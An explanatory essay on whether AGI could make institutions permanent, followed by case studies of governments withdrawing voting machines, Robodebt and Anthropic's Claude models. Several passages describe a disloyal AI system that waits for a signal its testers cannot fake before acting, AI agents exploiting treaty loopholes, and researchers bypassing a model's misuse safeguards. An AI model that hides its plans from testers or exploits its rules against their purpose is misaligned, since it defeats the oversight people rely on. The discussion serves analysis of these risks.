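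The first step assumes that people can solve the alignment problem, which means getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues concede that people know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling one another. Current AI systems sometimes act against their instructions, and in September 2026 LawAI, a legal research institute, called for a better investigation of one case involving OpenAI's models. But the founders of a permanent institution would need to solve only an easier version of the problem. Their AGI would not have to be more capable than people, and it would not have to compete with less carefully built AI, because the government could ban the competition. The founders could also tolerate small errors in its goals, since the alternative is to trust many generations of human successors, each of whom might change the goals more.

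Storing copies of the AGI is mostly a hardware problem, and it is the strongest part of the argument. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of having a particular digit wrong, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. A few more copies make errors extremely rare. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so they cannot all be kept in one building that might flood. A majority vote also corrects only damage to the copies, because any flaw in the original AGI will be present in all of them.

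Working systems are harder to check because an AI that governs has to keep learning, and its goals might shift as it learns. The institution could reset most systems to a tested state often enough to limit this change, and have less experienced copies supervise the rest. It could also simulate emergencies to see how a system behaves. However, a disloyal system might wait for a signal that its testers cannot fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest reading the system's internal computations to look for such plans, which assumes that someone will be able to interpret them. A more cautious institution could also forbid philosophy and new technology, so that its systems rarely encountered anything unfamiliar and its constitution lasted because little else changed.

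For the second step, Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and argue that it could keep it. In the extreme case, it could assign a loyal AI to watch each person, though they expect that much less would be enough. By their estimate, computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. Watching one person around the clock at that price would cost nearly $88,000 a year, so the extreme version depends on computing becoming much cheaper or society much richer, both of which they expect.

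They consider the arguments about storage and outside attack solid, but are less certain of those about alignment and changing goals. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth, since a society could stay stable that long by stagnating.

### Rulers who live longer and successors made to agree

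According to MacAskill, people have never controlled the distant future because they die, cannot choose the next generation's values, and cannot set up institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. An AGI with a constitution would solve the third problem, and other technologies might solve the first two.

Rulers could live indefinitely if medicine ended ageing or if they could copy their minds into computers. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Such copies would probably do more to keep a ruler in power than a longer life would. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four years longer, presumably because so many lose power in other ways. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks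 leaders' deaths were the main source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. A longer life would therefore help most in a regime already secure against coups. Loyal machines could provide that security. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a regime could make the loyalty of AI supporters permanent far more easily than that of people.

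Rulers might also design their future citizens. MacAskill expects most beings created after AGI to be AIs whose preferences someone has chosen, and thinks that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then do without secret police, because the citizens would sincerely approve of the regime. This would produce agreement more directly than the feedback of beliefs between people and language models, since nobody would have to change their mind.

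Values could become locked in without a dictator. If moral views improve partly because young people do not think like their parents, a well-meaning democracy that designed every new mind to share its current values would lose that source of improvement. Adults might also fix their own beliefs. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who chooses to become incapable of doubt, and he suspects that social pressure could lead ordinary people to do something similar.

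Two further developments would give those in power less to fear from outsiders. One is the concentration of power in a single state or alliance, which removes the foreign rivals that have ended so many regimes. The other is defence dominance, in which holding territory is much easier than taking it. MacAskill counts nuclear weapons as favouring defence because even a strong attacker fears retaliation. He thinks the distances between stars might favour it permanently, so that whoever settled a star system first could keep it. But he does not regard fixed borders alone as lock-in, because ideas could still cross them.

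### Lock-in escape velocity

A government would not need all this technology on its first day. MacAskill supposes that the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will hold power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and then use the 20 to secure another 40. If the terms keep doubling, the first ten add up to 10,230 years. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, after the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine added more than a year to life expectancy every year. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone knew how to make a regime permanent. As Finnveden and colleagues had noted, the leaders could also secure their power first and decide later which laws to preserve.

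How long the government lasts depends on what "very likely" means and on whether its risk of losing power falls over time. Suppose that risk is 5 per cent in the first 10 years. The table shows the government's chance of surviving in three cases: the risk stays at 5 per cent per decade, it stays at 5 per cent per stage with each stage twice as long as the last, or it halves from one stage to the next.

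| Time since the start | Same risk each decade | Same risk each stage | Risk halves each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (1 stage) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 310 years (5 stages) | 20% | 77% | 91% |
| 10,230 years (10 stages) | almost 0 | 60% | 90% |
| 10.5 million years (20 stages) | almost 0 | 36% | 90% |

In the first case, the government is more likely than not to fall within about 135 years, a long but not unusual lifespan. In the second case, which MacAskill's example resembles, it lasts far longer but is still certain to fall eventually, because the risk never shrinks from one stage to the next. It has a real chance of lasting forever only in the third case. MacAskill's general condition, given in a footnote, is that the yearly risk has to fall faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is the time since the start. In the second case, each stage is twice as long as the one before, which halves the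 yearly risk, so it falls only about as fast as 1/*t*.

The third case is demanding because the government has to reduce every kind of risk, including those it has not thought of. Suppose it eliminates all its known weaknesses but still has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a failure that no preparation can prevent. It then has about an even chance of falling within 7,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep its total risk to about 1 in 1.4 million a year. Nobody has run any institution for long enough to show that this is possible.

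These figures make it look doubtful that such a government would last "for ever". But in the second case, it has about a three in four chance of surviving for 310 years, which would be as bad as permanent for the dozen generations of citizens who lived under it.

### Whether history's changes would stop

MacAskill argues that a government could become permanent even though every one so far has changed or fallen, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in a slot. The analogy works only if something slows political change. Finnveden and colleagues argue that loyal AGI could do this for a dominant institution by removing four sources of past instability: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion.

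If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will enter one eventually. With a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, the probability that it does so within 1,000 years is about 63 per cent. But this assumes that permanent states can exist, which sceptics about lock-in deny.

The economist Robin Hanson is such a sceptic. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022), a response to an earlier book by MacAskill, points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members and still change their values. Software also stops working properly over time, even though it does not age. The defenders can answer that no firm has been able to restart its founder and ask for a ruling. That difference is real, but old software usually fails because the things around it have changed, and a founder restarted after 500 years would have the same problem.

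Hanson also objects that immortal minds don't automatically take over the world, since many of them might compete, as bacteria do. A reader replying to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, similarly argued that if several undying institutions had conflicting values, natural selection might operate among them, and the outcome would be no more settled than the course of evolution. Someone replying to *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* likewise objected that its prediction of a global dictatorship relies on one actor gaining uncontested control before anyone else can respond.

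The most important gap in the case for lock-in is that the step-by-step argument explains much less about how an institution would gain dominance than about how it might keep it. MacAskill does give a reason to expect an institution to gain it, which is that a small lead in AI could grow quickly once AI speeds up its own development. A single country could also entrench its own government without ruling the world, but that government's permanence would depend on the country's ability to keep rivals out. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), even Karnofsky, who believes that this century could shape the very long run, counts lock-in among the weakest parts of the case for that belief.

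### Errors in the goals and disputes over their meaning

An institution that preserves its goals perfectly also preserves the mistakes in them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asks readers to imagine AI trained on the values of the 1960s, whose moral defects many people at the time would not have recognized. Today's values presumably have defects that are just as hard to see. MacAskill agrees, and argued in a February 2026 interview with Wiblin that nobody should try to lock in today's best guesses. This is a reason not to build such an institution, but it does not show that building one would be impossible, since a regime can be wrong and still last a long time.

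Protecting against errors may conflict with permanence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI would never help it override other countries' sovereignty. An AI system might keep this guarantee itself but help develop a successor that doesn't. One possible solution in the paper is for each system to refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same guarantee. The paper warns that steering AI is already difficult and that making the results last through many generations would presumably be harder. If a new generation of AI arrived every year and each handover had a 99 per cent chance of preserving the guarantee, the chance that it survived would fall to about half after 69 years.

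A guarantee of this kind works by removing developers' ability to change an AI's goals, which they count on in case those goals turn out to be wrong. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that anyone who can lock in a good principle can use the same method to lock in a malicious one.

Even a constitution without errors has to be interpreted. Suppose one written in 2040 guarantees every household enough to live on. A century later, some households might consist of one person and several AIs that may or may not be conscious. Before the original AGI can decide whether the AIs count, it has to learn what they are, and its answer may depend on who explains them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest explaining the situation to many copies of the AGI in different ways and letting them debate it. If the copies still disagreed, the institution could choose an answer that was safe though not ideal. That may be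 sensible, but it gives some power over the constitution to whoever writes the explanations or decides which answer is safe. They could change what the constitution does without changing its text, as happened when an update to American disability software changed how examiners decided claims.

*Treaty-Following AI* warns that AI agents built to obey a treaty might exploit its loopholes, whether or not a state told them to. An AGI that enforces a constitution might likewise follow the text exactly and still defeat its purpose.

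The text that Anthropic calls a constitution, which describes how its AI model Claude should behave, is the closest existing document to a constitution for an AI. It has the opposite weakness, because one company can change any part of it. In a comment published by Reason (2026), Andy Hall objected that Anthropic writes the document, interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it the next day. Making an AGI permanent would take that power away from its makers without giving anyone else the power to correct it.

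### Outside shocks and second thoughts

Natural disasters are a smaller threat to a machine-run institution than they are to people. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending humanity or permanently destroying civilisation. An institution facing the same risk would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years, even with no other dangers. But the main threat to people from an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption is that dust would block the sun and kill crops. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared, and a pandemic would not affect them.

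Finnveden and colleagues worry more about computer security. A world that relies on one central system might be vulnerable to a single attack that a world with many different systems would survive. Keeping copies of the system in a hundred countries does not protect it if the same intrusion works on every copy.

They make a full exception only for alien civilisations, which might be stronger than anything from Earth. In Jones's sequels, people bring down Colossus with help from the Martians, who turn out to want half of Earth's oxygen. Hanson thinks real competition from aliens is about a billion years away, so nobody should count on it as a way out.

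Rulers may also choose to reconsider an arrangement meant to be permanent. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might later give up power or rethink their values. He thinks this is unlikely because people usually improve their moral views by having to answer opponents, which a dictator never has to do. Long life could help a little, since it would give rulers time to learn from their mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues raise the possibility that hardly anyone would want to build an institution they could not change themselves. If so, most founders would keep the power to change it, and everyone else would have to persuade them to use that power.

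The founders could instead let voters change the institution's policies, since the method does not require fixed ones. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except those its founders endorsed, such as elections or moral argument. An AGI could in principle protect the right to vote as firmly as it could protect a dictator. But somebody must first have enough power to set up such an institution. *All Watched Over* (2026) compares this with revolutions that end in authoritarian rule, and doubts that centralised means will lead to a decentralised future. Hanson similarly warns that a central authority strong enough to keep the world's options open might itself close them. MacAskill had acknowledged part of this problem in his earlier book as the lock-in paradox, in which people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop someone else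 from locking in something worse.

There is nevertheless a case for giving up the chance to reconsider. Forethought and finm (2026), in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, argue that some agreements benefit everyone only while the future is uncertain, like insuring a house before lightning strikes. Suppose two states each have an even chance of dominating the world, and each considers half the world's resources 80 per cent as good as all of them. An agreement to share is then worth 0.8 to each state, compared with 0.5 for the gamble. Once one state has won, it would rather have everything, so it will refuse to sign an agreement or will break one it has already signed.

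An AGI-enforced treaty between two states could hold the winner to the agreement if each state could verify that all of the other's military and police machines obeyed it. Such a treaty is valuable because the winner cannot back out. But unless the treaty allowed for changes, the same machines would also stop both peoples from changing it if they later agreed that it was a mistake.

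## What happened when governments withdrew automated systems

Governments have so far withdrawn voting computers, debt-collection software and language models, none of which could prevent its own removal. Besides switching a system off, someone had to get the work done another way and repair any harm the system had caused. Stopping a system took as little as one evening, but repairing the harm took years, and some of it could not be repaired.

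### Voting machines in the Netherlands, Ireland and Germany

Dutch municipalities bought voting computers during the 1990s, and by 2006 almost all voters in the Netherlands used them. A voter pressed a button, the machine stored the choice in its memory, and after the polls closed it printed the totals. It kept no paper record of individual votes, so a recount could only produce the same totals.

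Amsterdam switched to voting machines in 2006, later than the other big cities. One resident, the computer expert Rop Gonggrijp, responded by starting a campaign group whose name means "We do not trust voting computers". That October the group showed on television that anyone who had a few minutes alone with a machine from Nedap, the main supplier, could swap its program chips and make it report false totals. The group also found that a radio receiver could pick up signals from the machine and sometimes reveal how a person was voting.

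The government acted sooner on the radio signals, because they could reveal votes and Dutch law requires a secret ballot. The intelligence service found that machines from a smaller supplier, Sdu, emitted even more revealing signals, and the government withdrew approval for the Sdu machines three weeks before the general election of November 2006. About 35 municipalities lost their machines. Amsterdam went back to paper ballots and red pencils, and the election took place on time.

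The Dutch government meant its return to paper ballots to be temporary. In September 2007 a commission recommended one machine to print each voter's choice on a ballot for the voter to check, and another to count the ballots. Ministers then concluded that nobody could guarantee, at a reasonable cost, that the printers wouldn't reveal people's votes, as the earlier machines could. In May 2008 they abandoned voting computers altogether and settled on paper ballots counted by hand. Municipalities had to write off several thousand machines. Dutch voters still mark their ballots in pencil, although officials use software to add up the local results.

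Ireland bought about 7,500 Nedap voting machines before any independent body had examined them. It tried them in three constituencies in the 2002 general election and planned to use them nationwide in June 2004. That spring a newly appointed commission reported that it could not vouch for their accuracy and secrecy, and the government cancelled the launch about six weeks beforehand. The cancellation barely affected most Irish voters because they had never stopped using paper.

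The state kept the machines in storage for years, at further expense. Ministers did not decide to scrap them until 2009, perhaps because doing so meant admitting that the money was gone. The whole project had cost about €55 million, and in 2012 a recycling company bought the machines for about €70,000, a little over €9 each.

In Germany, about two million people voted on Nedap machines in the federal election of 2005. Two voters, Joachim Wiesner and his son Ulrich, challenged the use of the machines, and in March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in their favour. The court held that elections must be public, so any citizen must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without special technical knowledge. A machine that stores votes only in its memory doesn't meet this requirement, even if it counts perfectly. Having experts test the machine isn't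 enough, because citizens would still have to trust the experts.

The judges let the 2005 result stand because they had no evidence of a miscount. They also allowed voting machines that let voters check the result, for example by recording each vote on paper as well. But German authorities have held every federal election since the ruling with paper ballots.

The Wiesners did not have to prove that any vote had been lost or miscounted, whereas British subpostmasters had to find a fault in Horizon before a court would doubt its figures. The German rule makes withdrawal much easier because people can object to a system even if they cannot inspect it.

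Going back to paper was easy in all three countries, mainly because elections take up only a few days every few years and counting is simple work that many people can share. If sorting and checking each ballot takes 15 seconds, six people can count a polling station's 1,000 ballots in about 40 minutes. Volunteers can learn the work in an evening. An Irish count takes much longer because voters rank the candidates, but Irish officials had kept counting by hand. Deciding benefit claims, by contrast, is continuous, complex work that can't be handed to many volunteers after an evening's training.

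### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme took longer to stop, and stopping it undid much less of the harm. The welfare agency had long compared the income that benefit recipients reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. When the two did not match, staff investigated and sometimes asked employers for pay records. From 2015 the agency eliminated most of this investigation. Software spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, calculated a debt and sent a notice, and the recipient had to prove the debt wrong.

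Income averaging fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 of income to every fortnight of the year, including those without work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. The person owes nothing, but may need payslips from several years ago to prove it.

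The agency had been investigating about 20,000 cases a year. At the height of the scheme, the software opened about as many each week.

People who challenged their debts could win without affecting the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, decided in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal, so no higher court could make a ruling that applied to everyone. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients did not hear of them. When Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the agency reduced her debt to zero, which left the court little to decide.

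A second case, brought by Deanna Amato, could continue because the government had already taken her tax refund. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts on the basis of averaging alone. Days later it conceded her case, and the court declared the decision behind her debt invalid. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that it might need a change in the law.

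Staff then went back to establishing debts from evidence such as payslips and bank statements. They could not have handled the software's million cases a year, but they did not need to, because most of those cases should never have existed. Resuming manual work is much easier when the government can drop the extra work that the machine made possible. New Zealand could not do that without changing its law.

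#### Refunds and settlements

The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. Under a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to repay more than A$720 million, drop A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the A$112 million was for interest and also had to cover legal costs. It averaged at most A$280 each for about 400,000 people.

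A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, then revealed new evidence, and the claimants appealed against their own settlement. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a new settlement that adds A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Including legal and administrative costs, the new settlement totals A$548.5 million. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that about 125,000 people will share the compensation. The average is A$3,800 each.

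People had to register by 6 March 2026 to receive compensation from the proposed Robodebt settlement, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). If the group was about as large as in the first settlement, roughly seven in ten did not register. A court has to set a deadline, but Robodebt had treated people who did not answer a letter as debtors, and some of the people least able to deal with official letters have probably now missed out on compensation too.

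SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to include cancelled debts as well as money paid out, since A$1.76 billion in unlawful claims plus the two settlements comes to about A$2.42 billion. The refunds and settlements alone come to about A$1.4 billion. In September 2026, the government was still adjusting the remedy and planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without that exemption, people compensated for wrongly reduced benefits could have had their benefits reduced again.

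The royal commission found that the scheme had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and had caused at least three known suicides. Some victims went without food. The government accepted in a statement to parliament, the Attorney-General's Department's *Questions without notice*, that the greatest harm could not be measured in money. Refunds reversed almost all of the debts, and the second settlement partly acknowledged the other harm, but the harm to the families of those who died was strictly irreversible. A scheme that is easy to switch off can therefore still do permanent damage while it runs, as this one did over four years.

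### The Pentagon and Claude

In Australia, the people who most wanted Robodebt to end had no authority over it. In 2026, by contrast, the head of the US Department of Defense ordered the removal of an AI model that many of its users there wanted to keep.

The model was Anthropic's Claude, the first of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks. A source in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* said it was mainly used to sift through intelligence reports, summarise them and find patterns faster than an analyst could. It also worked inside Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that organises intelligence and helps to select targets. A retired admiral told CBS News that the military was using AI to process about a thousand potential targets a day, with a human still involved. The AI's output was formally advice, but at that pace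 nobody could repeat all the analysis by hand.

Anthropic's terms did not allow the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, the department's head, Pete Hegseth, announced on 27 February that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. He made the formal determination on 3 March. On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to dates from the later court ruling reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That put the deadline at 2 September.

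The order covered key systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, and applied to contractors' work for the Pentagon. Only Davies could grant an exemption. To get one, a unit had to show that the work was critical to national security operations and had no viable alternative, and submit a plan for limiting the risk.

#### Resistance and recertification

In a Reuters report carried by Military Times, officials, staff and contractors said they were reluctant to give up Claude. Some delayed because they were still using it to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to switch fully to a rival or leave in a way that let them return quickly. One official said most staff were complying because nobody wanted to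 end their career over it.

Some staff resumed doing the work themselves, on a small scale. The same official said that people were in some cases using Microsoft Excel to query large sets of data, a task Claude had done before. The staff still knew how to use a spreadsheet because they had had Claude for less than two years, but the official considered the change wasteful.

The main obstacle to replacement was certification, which a new model needs before it can run on military or classified networks. One contractor expected this to take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said replacing an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven because its developers had used Anthropic's coding tool to make many of the prompts and workflows.

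By 17 March the Pentagon was already working to install other models, though its chief AI officer said that even starting the transition in operations against Iran would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The US and Israel had attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel told Janes that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems.

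#### Two accounts of Maven

On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work in Maven had moved "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reported Michael's view that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT models to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

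This conflicts with an October BBC article, which MyJoyOnline published in Ghana as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The article cites several people who said the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and in operations against Iran. Several sources said Claude was part of Maven. When the BBC asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" but did not explain why it had missed its own deadline.

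Both accounts come from people with reasons to slant them. Michael had to show that an order he supported was working, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors, who as a group had disliked the order from the start. Michael and the BBC's sources may also mean different things by moving the work. Palantir could have made another model the standard choice in Maven months earlier while some units went on running older workflows with Claude. But Michael said that all of the Maven work had moved, and if the BBC's sources are right, that was false. The BBC had several sources, and the Pentagon didn't announce that it had stopped using Claude until after the BBC asked, so the removal probably finished around early October, about seven months after the order.

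Even that may overstate it. In November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply chain activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer did not rule out other uses, such as finding weaknesses in software. He had earlier said the government was handling Anthropic's Mythos model separately for that purpose.

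Seven months is much less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders estimated, but his estimate was for replacing a whole system, and the Pentagon mostly changed the model inside systems it kept. Meanwhile, it was relying more on Maven. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reported that the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data analysis systems. The department now has several suppliers, so it can change the model more easily than before, but leaving Palantir would be harder than it was in March.

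Users did not recover everything they lost. Developers had to abandon agents they had built to search through data, and Saunders reported lost productivity and a substantial cost but gave no figure. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. This comparison is not a fair test of the replacement models, because the official blamed the government's unclassified platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email.

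#### The courts

Anthropic challenged the withdrawal in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that a federal court in California struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. The government needed to win only one case. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

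The Pentagon stopped using Claude partly because it feared that the supplier, Anthropic, might withdraw it. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting of Anthropic by two votes to one. According to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of a heavily restricted model shutting down in the middle of a military operation. It was enough for them that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory change it through updates.

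### The June 2026 shut-off

Anthropic's models were suddenly shut down in June on the orders of the US government. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

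At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company disabled both versions for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. American customers and government agencies therefore lost access too.

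Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government had learned of it. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could find too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. Outsiders could not easily judge between them because the government did not publish its letter.

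Anthropic's other models kept working, and the obvious fallback was Opus 4.8. Most of Fable's users had had access for only three days and could return to what they had used the week before. Companies that had already built Fable into their work had more to do. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* advised them to check their promises to customers, data rules and testing requirements before switching to another model. Mythos's users had the poorest substitute because, according to Anthropic, no other model was as good at finding weaknesses in software.

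On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a first group of users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, customers got it back through platforms Anthropic controls. Anthropic said access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible. Mythos's foreign users were still waiting for approval.

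Anthropic added a filter to Fable before bringing it back. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in more than 99 per cent of cases the filter blocks the method Amazon found, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the filter stops. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable new models for testing. The shut-off was temporary, but it left the government with more influence over future releases.

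This was by far the fastest of the withdrawals, but the public was given no reasons for it, whereas people in Germany and Australia could read a court's reasons. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the government had no published standard for deciding when a model should face controls. It might restrict only models that let an enemy do something new, or any model with a dangerous ability, even if others already have it. Hoefer grants a serious case for acting early, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But officials who can use this power overnight and without public reasons can also interrupt services that people depend on.

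Users in other countries had no say in the order. The European Commission said it underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. A European agency that had relied on Fable would have had full legal authority over how it used the model, but no control over whether the model was still available on Monday morning.

### What the withdrawals had in common

In every case an alternative had survived, so none of these governments had to rebuild a lost skill. Dutch and Irish officials could still run a paper election, Australian staff could still read a payslip, the Pentagon had three other suppliers, and Fable's users had the previous model. The history of Japan's supposed return from guns to swords is disputed, but it appears to fit this pattern, since Japanese warriors had never stopped carrying swords.

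Governments had also depended on these systems for a fairly short time. Claude had been on the Pentagon's classified networks for less than two years, and Robodebt ran for about four. Some Dutch towns had used voting computers for more than a decade, but on only a few days in that time, and plenty of people remembered voting on paper. The amount of practice that people have missed probably matters more than the number of years.

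Courts forced governments to act in Germany and Australia, but they played a smaller part elsewhere. In Ireland a commission forced the government to act, and at the Pentagon a court only allowed an order to stand after another court had rejected part of its basis. It seems to matter more whether the people who want to end a system have authority over it. Hegseth had that authority, and he removed a model in about seven months even though its users liked it and the country was using it in a war. It took about four years for Robodebt's victims, who had no such authority, to stop a scheme that had no legal basis.

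Pressure from rival countries made no difference to the voting machines or Robodebt, since no country gains an advantage over another by counting votes faster. It did affect the Pentagon, which never considered doing without AI. Voting computers were the only class of machine that any of these governments gave up, and there was little outside pressure to keep them.

The known cases don't show that governments can usually withdraw a system if they want to, because withdrawals are easier to find than failures to withdraw. Withdrawals make news, produce court rulings and leave contracts behind, while an official who decides that withdrawing a system would be too difficult may leave no record at all. Suppose that governments regret 100 systems and withdraw ten. If journalists report eight of those ten and only two of the 90 that stay, then eight in ten of the known cases will be withdrawals,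 although governments withdrew only one in ten of the systems they regretted.

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to correct for this, but it helps only partly. It lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in several Western countries had paused or cancelled. The list shows that withdrawals are not freak events, but it gives no rate, because nobody knows how many systems officials wanted to cancel but kept. It may also miss systems that agencies quietly let lapse.

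A list made up only of withdrawals would leave out systems that stayed, such as Horizon and India's voting machines. India has voted by machine nationwide since 2004, and in April 2024 its Supreme Court rejected petitions that asked, among other things, for a return to paper ballots. That is not necessarily lock-in, since the judges were satisfied with the machines and many Indians may be too. But with more than 900 million registered voters, India would find it much harder to go back than Ireland did.

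| Case | Who ordered it | What took over | Time | Cost | Not restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, voting computers | Ministers, after a campaign | Paper, counted by hand | 19 months from the televised test to the final decision | Several thousand machines written off | Quick counts |
| Ireland, voting computers | Ministers, after a commission's report | Paper, which most voters had never left | Weeks to cancel, 8 years to dispose of the machines | About €55 million | The money |
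| Germany, voting computers | Constitutional Court | Paper | 3½ years from election to ruling | Machines written off | Nothing significant |
| Australia, Robodebt | Government, facing defeat in court | Staff checking evidence | About 4 years to stop, 6½ more to the latest settlement | About A$1.4 billion in refunds and settlements | Lives, health, years of distress |
| Pentagon, Claude | Head of the department | Rival models, some spreadsheets | About 7 months | No total published | Custom agents and workflows |
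| United States, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Older and rival models | Hours to stop, 19 days to Fable's return | No total published | Some harmless uses that the new filter blocks |

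## Deciding on adoption when withdrawal may be impossible

Irish ministers could have saved most of the money they spent on voting machines by waiting for an independent report before buying them. But if the machines had been good, waiting would have delayed their use in elections. A government therefore needs a way to weigh the risk of a mistake it can't undo against the benefits it would lose by waiting.

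### Option value

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers. If the officials preserve the forest, they can change their minds next year, but if loggers clear it, they can't. Sunstein (2008) explains in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that Arrow and Fisher concluded officials should subtract option value from the expected benefits of logging to account for the later choices it removes. Option value is the extra worth of keeping later choices open while people learn more.

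Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar problem in a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

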